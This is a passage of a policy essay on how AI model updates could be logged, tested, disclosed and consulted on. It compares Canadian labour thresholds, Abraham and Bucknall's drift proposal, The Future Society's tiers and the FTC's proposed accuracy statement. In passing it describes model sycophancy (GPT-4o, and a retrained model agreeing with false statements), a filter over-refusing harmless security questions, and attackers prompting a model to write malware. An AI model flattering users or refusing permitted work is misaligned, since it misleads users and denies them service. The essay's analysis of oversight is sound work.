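They suggest two ways to measure drift. One uses embeddings, lists of numbers that place texts with similar meanings close together, to check whether the set of answers as a whole has shifted in meaning. The other counts how often the model keeps to a required format. If a business's software can read only that format, and the share of replies using it falls from 99 to 93 per cent, the software would fail on seven replies in 100 instead of one, even if every fact in them was right.

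The component trigger is the easiest to apply because the company does not have to measure any effect. An xAI employee's rewrite of Grok's prompt would have triggered it, whatever effect the rewrite had. But the list of components leaves out the model's weights. If a company retrains a model and the tests show little change, the proposal does not clearly require even a log entry. Adding weights to the list would close this gap with almost no extra work.

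Updated documentation may also fail to reach the people affected. Abraham and Bucknall would require it under the transparency provisions of the EU's Code of Practice, but documents produced under those provisions do not go to ordinary users. Their proposed re-evaluation would fall under Article 55 of the EU AI Act, which covers only models with systemic risk. The proposal does not settle whether a company must finish the re-evaluation before it releases the update, which matters a great deal when the update fixes something dangerous.

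Abraham and Bucknall do not settle which behaviours matter or how to set the drift threshold. They concede that companies may optimise their models for the fixed tests while behaviour drifts elsewhere. Separate triggers limit the damage, because a company that games the drift test still has to log its new prompt, and outsiders can then look at what happened on that date. Abraham and Bucknall expect companies to resist numerical thresholds, since these would raise their costs, expose them to audits and reduce their freedom to change the service quietly.

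### Tiers based on an update's purpose

*Proportional oversight for AI model updates can boost AI adoption*, a paper from The Future Society, sorts updates mainly by their purpose. It recommends a comprehensive risk assessment for updates that expand a model's capabilities, add features or bring it to a new platform. Minor performance improvements and updates to developers' tools would need a simplified assessment or none. The paper aims to encourage safety improvements but does not specify what assessment they would need. It also recommends public, standardised documentation for every model change, so updates that were not assessed would still be recorded.

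A company can usually identify an update's purpose before building it, so planning is easier than under a test of effects. However, the purpose may have little to do with the result. OpenAI intended its April 2025 update of GPT-4o to make better use of feedback and memory. A filter that stops patients from asking about painkillers would probably count as a safety improvement.

A protective purpose does not make an update safe, as the paper's own example shows. A single update to CrowdStrike's security software, which customers had installed to protect their machines, crashed 8.5 million computers. The tiers would be safer if an update's purpose set the minimum assessment and test results could raise it.

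### When to consult

Neither proposal would give the people affected a say before a change is final. The Signal Industries case shows that consultation can achieve little once a company has decided. The union argued that the duty to bargain included a duty to reconsider the closure. The board disagreed because the law allows but does not require a plan to cover alternatives to the change.

Many customers mainly want help adapting to a new model. A hospital might accept a new model if it can keep the old snapshot for 60 days and compare both versions on its own cases. The company can usefully discuss such arrangements after it has decided on the release. But if an update would permanently remove something people depend on, such as answers about medicines in a pharmacy's app, the company should consult them before deciding.

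Consultation also requires someone to represent the people an update affects. Business customers can represent themselves. Employees may have a union or works council, but it deals with their employer rather than the AI company, so the employer has to tell it about the update. Consumers usually have no representative. OpenAI promised to let some users try updates early, but volunteers are likely to be enthusiasts. A regulator could instead appoint a small panel that includes people who use the model for medical, financial or legal questions, and require the company to publish its reply to the panel's concerns.

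The case for consultation is strongest when an update is likely to make an important use substantially worse and the people affected cannot keep the old version. If they can keep it, notice is usually enough, because they can decline the update.

A time limit would stop either side from using consultation to delay indefinitely. Saskatchewan's limit is 90 days, but 30 would probably be enough for most model updates. If the two sides still disagreed, a business customer could cancel its contract without penalty, just as the union can end its collective agreement under British Columbia's public service law. That would give the AI company a reason to listen to its customers without letting any of them veto an update.

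### Updates to workplace tools already announced

Some unions have negotiated a right to notice of AI. Politico's journalists, for example, negotiated 60 days' notice of new AI tools. It is less clear whether an update to a tool already in use would count as a new tool.

Suppose a newsroom gives notice of a tool that suggests headlines. Six months later, the supplier updates it to write and publish summaries too. The union could argue that this is a new tool under the same name, and the publisher could reply that it is the same product under the same contract. French judges have ruled both ways, letting France Télévisions update its chatbot without consultation but requiring CS Group to consult over its skills software.

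The union's reading better fits the purpose of the Politico clause, because the clause is about effects on jobs. But an arbitrator who focused on the word "new" might disagree, much as Kenneth Swan did when Canada Post reprogrammed its sorting machines. A union could avoid the dispute by specifying in its agreement that an update counts as a new tool if it changes which tasks the tool performs, who has to use it or what managers do with its output.

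The employer may not learn of an update early enough to give the union the required notice. If the supplier gives the employer 14 days' warning, the employer cannot give the union 60. The employer could solve this by using a fixed snapshot of the model or by negotiating a longer notice period with the supplier. For smaller updates, the agreement could require only that the employer forward the supplier's notices within a few days. French employers must already give their works councils similar information about any change to software that manages staff.

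### The FTC's proposal on undisclosed objectives

American consumer law may already require companies to disclose some changes in how a model answers. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces the federal ban on deceptive business practices, proposed a policy statement on AI in July 2026. The FTC reasons that AI companies have led people to expect that their systems will try to give accurate answers and pursue the user's objectives, according to Arnold & Porter's *FTC’s Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (2026), a law firm's analysis. A company that deliberately steers answers towards some other objective, without adequate disclosure, may therefore deceive its users. Frankfurt Kurnit's *FTC Seeks Comment on AI Accuracy Policy Statement* (2026) adds that the agency quotes the companies' own marketing as evidence of what users expect.

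The proposal is not specifically about updates, but its baseline is useful. It compares a model with what the company has led people to expect, rather than with an earlier version, so it could cover a restriction present at launch, such as the hidden one in Claude Fable 5.

According to Arnold & Porter, a disclosure may not be enough if it is "buried in terms of service", or if it is made only once and later marketing obscures it. By that reasoning, Anthropic's paragraph in a 319-page document might not have been enough. It is uncertain whether the FTC would have pursued the case, because its main concern is ideological distortion and Anthropic's restriction had a different purpose.

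Under the proposal, mistakes caused by technical limits are not deceptive unless a company misrepresents how common they are. Spencer Fane (2026), another law firm, reports that the agency is also not concerned with blocking illegal content or preventing cyberattacks. GPT-4o's flattery and the server faults that made Claude's answers worse would probably be excluded too, since neither company intended them. The proposal therefore can't replace a rule that covers unplanned changes.

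The FTC's commissioners voted 2–0 to seek comments (FTC, 2026) on its *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026). The statement appeared in the Federal Register, the US government's official journal, on 7 July, and comments closed on 31 July. At the end of August the Register still listed it as a proposal. Even a final policy statement would only explain how the agency interprets existing law.

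The statement is controversial partly because it also targets state laws. The FTC argues that federal law may override a state law, such as Colorado's AI Act, to the extent that the state law requires companies to deceive users. The main dispute is over who decides what counts as accurate. *Comment of Bilal Sayyed on the Federal Trade Commission’s Proposed Policy Statement* (Sayyed, 2026) agrees that consumers deserve to know when a system pursues objectives materially different from those they reasonably expect, but says other parts of the statement depart from the agency's established approach. *EFF Joins Call for FTC to Drop Its Disastrous AI Policy Proposal* (Noble and Tsukayama, 2026), written for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, urges the agency to withdraw the statement and argues that the government may not make itself "the arbiter of truth". Arnold & Porter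 expects companies to argue that terms such as "objectivity" are too vague and that the policy restricts free speech.

A notice rule for updates would avoid much of this dispute because no official would have to decide which answers were true. A company could report, for example, that it changed a filter on 15 June and that refusals of medical questions rose from 4 to 9 per cent. Companies might still object to being forced to publish anything, but a requirement to publish dates and test results is easier to defend than an official standard of objectivity.

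### Objections to notice

Some changes cannot wait for advance notice. When OpenAI found that GPT-4o had become sycophantic, it changed the system prompt late that night. Having to wait even a week would have prolonged the harm. The rule should allow notice after the fact for urgent fixes, as EU rules do for the smallest changes to banks' risk models. A company could release an urgent fix at once, publish a short notice within two days and finish its tests within two weeks. To discourage false emergencies, the rule could require the company to record the danger and to withdraw the fix if it missed the testing deadline without good reason.

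Disclosure can also help attackers, so the public notice of a new filter could give only the date, the filter's general purpose and the ordinary uses that might be refused more often. The company would send the details to a regulator in confidence.

Users cannot check a confidential notice, and a regulator without enough staff may file it unread. If 30 companies each sent five a month and each notice took two hours to review, the work would occupy about two full-time employees. That is affordable, but the regulator would need people who understood the filters. Companies may also prefer secrecy for commercial reasons. The details should therefore become public after, say, 90 days, unless the regulator agrees that they are still dangerous.

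A third objection is that people stop reading frequent notices. Ferrario and Hatherley distinguish three reasons why users may fail to understand an update. The company may never have recorded the information, the user may be unable to find it in time, or it may arrive in a form the user cannot apply. A complete log solves the first problem without tiring users, because they do not have to read it. Only messages sent directly to users demand their attention, so the threshold should be higher for sending a message than for logging an update.

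Ferrario and Hatherley point out that even people who understand a change may lack the authority to question the system or seek a second opinion. The notice therefore has to reach someone who can act on it. A company that releases an update gradually should also tell each customer the date when that customer's service will change.

Delay is the most serious drawback, and how much harm it does depends on the duty. Suppose people ask a model 2 million medical questions a week, and an update would cut dangerous answers from three in 1,000 to one. Each week of delay then allows 4,000 dangerous answers that the update would have prevented. But suppose one such update in ten backfires and causes 60,000 dangerous answers before the company withdraws it, and a week of testing would reveal the fault. On average, the testing prevents 6,000 dangerous answers and allows 3,600, because nine updates in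 ten would have helped from the start. Waiting a further three weeks for a notice period to end would allow another 10,800 and prevent none.

With these figures, a week of testing is worthwhile, but a month's advance notice is not. If only one update in 100 backfired, even the week of testing would do more harm than good. Companies know how often they have had to withdraw updates, so a regulator should ask for those records before it sets a waiting period.

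### Five updates in one month

A single month of updates shows where the rules disagree. Suppose an AI company with 10 million users makes these changes in June:

- **Bug fix, 3 June.** A server fault has been cutting off long answers in 2 per cent of requests, and engineers repair it.
- **Prompt change, 8 June.** A new sentence in the system prompt asks for shorter answers. Capability scores stay the same, but the share of answers about medicines that mention side effects falls from 80 to 55 per cent.
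- **New filter, 15 June.** Attackers have found wording that makes the model write malicious software. The company blocks it the same day, but the filter also blocks 30 per cent of harmless questions from customers' security staff.
- **Further training, 20 June.** The company trains the model to sound warmer. It answers factual questions as well as before, but now agrees with false statements 18 per cent of the time instead of 10.
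- **Replacement behind an alias, 27 June.** The alias moves to a new model that scores 12 points higher in mathematics but reads invoices correctly 91 per cent of the time instead of 96.

In the table, we assume that a capability shift of five points requires re-evaluation under Abraham and Bucknall's proposal, and that the fixed prompts for measuring drift include no false statements and show little change after the further training. For the Canadian column, we apply the Code's two thresholds to effects on users and ignore its definition of technological change.

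| Update | Canadian thresholds | Abraham and Bucknall | The Future Society | FTC proposal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bug fix | Notice | Probably nothing | Simplified assessment or none | Nothing |
| Prompt change | Notice, perhaps consultation | Log entry, updated documentation | Probably a simplified assessment | Probably nothing |
| New filter | Notice, perhaps consultation | Log entry, perhaps full re-evaluation | Encouraged, with no stated duty | Nothing |
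| Further training | Notice, if the company foresees the effect | Nothing | Simplified assessment or none | Nothing, unless the company meant the model to flatter |
| Replacement | Notice, perhaps consultation | Full re-evaluation, updated documentation | Comprehensive assessment | Probably nothing |

The further training is the most worrying case, because it resembles the GPT-4o update and could fail to trigger any of the four rules. The Canadian threshold depends on what the company expects, and the company expects only a warmer tone. Requiring a log entry for every change to the weights would at least create a record. A required test for agreement with false statements would reveal the fault before release, and a rise from 10 to 18 per cent should stop the release until the company has investigated it.

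The rules differ most on the new filter. A Canadian notice period would leave the model open to attackers for 120 days. Abraham and Bucknall's proposal might require a full re-evaluation because refusals had changed, while The Future Society would encourage the filter without stating what checks it needed. The company should be free to release the filter at once. It would log the change that day, tell business customers within two days that some security questions might fail, and send the regulator the details. Testing over the next two weeks could show how to narrow the filter.

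For the bug fix, information about the fault is more useful to customers than information about the repair. A business that processed long documents in May may have stored incomplete answers without noticing. It needs the dates and the share of requests affected so it can rerun the work. Delaying the repair to give advance notice would only have prolonged the fault.

The shorter prompt looks trivial in a log, and a pharmacy reading the entry would not learn that warnings about side effects had become rarer. The company would discover this only by separately testing the model's answers about medicines. It would then have to notify customers who rely on those answers, but it would not need to repeat its tests for dangerous capabilities. It might prefer to reword the prompt so that the model keeps the warnings.

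The company should fully re-evaluate the replacement before moving the alias, and give everyone who uses the alias advance notice. The new model is better overall but less accurate on invoices, so the customers who process invoices have the best claim to be consulted. If the company keeps the old snapshot available for 60 days, these customers can test the new model on their own invoices and negotiate a longer transition or look for another supplier before they have to switch.
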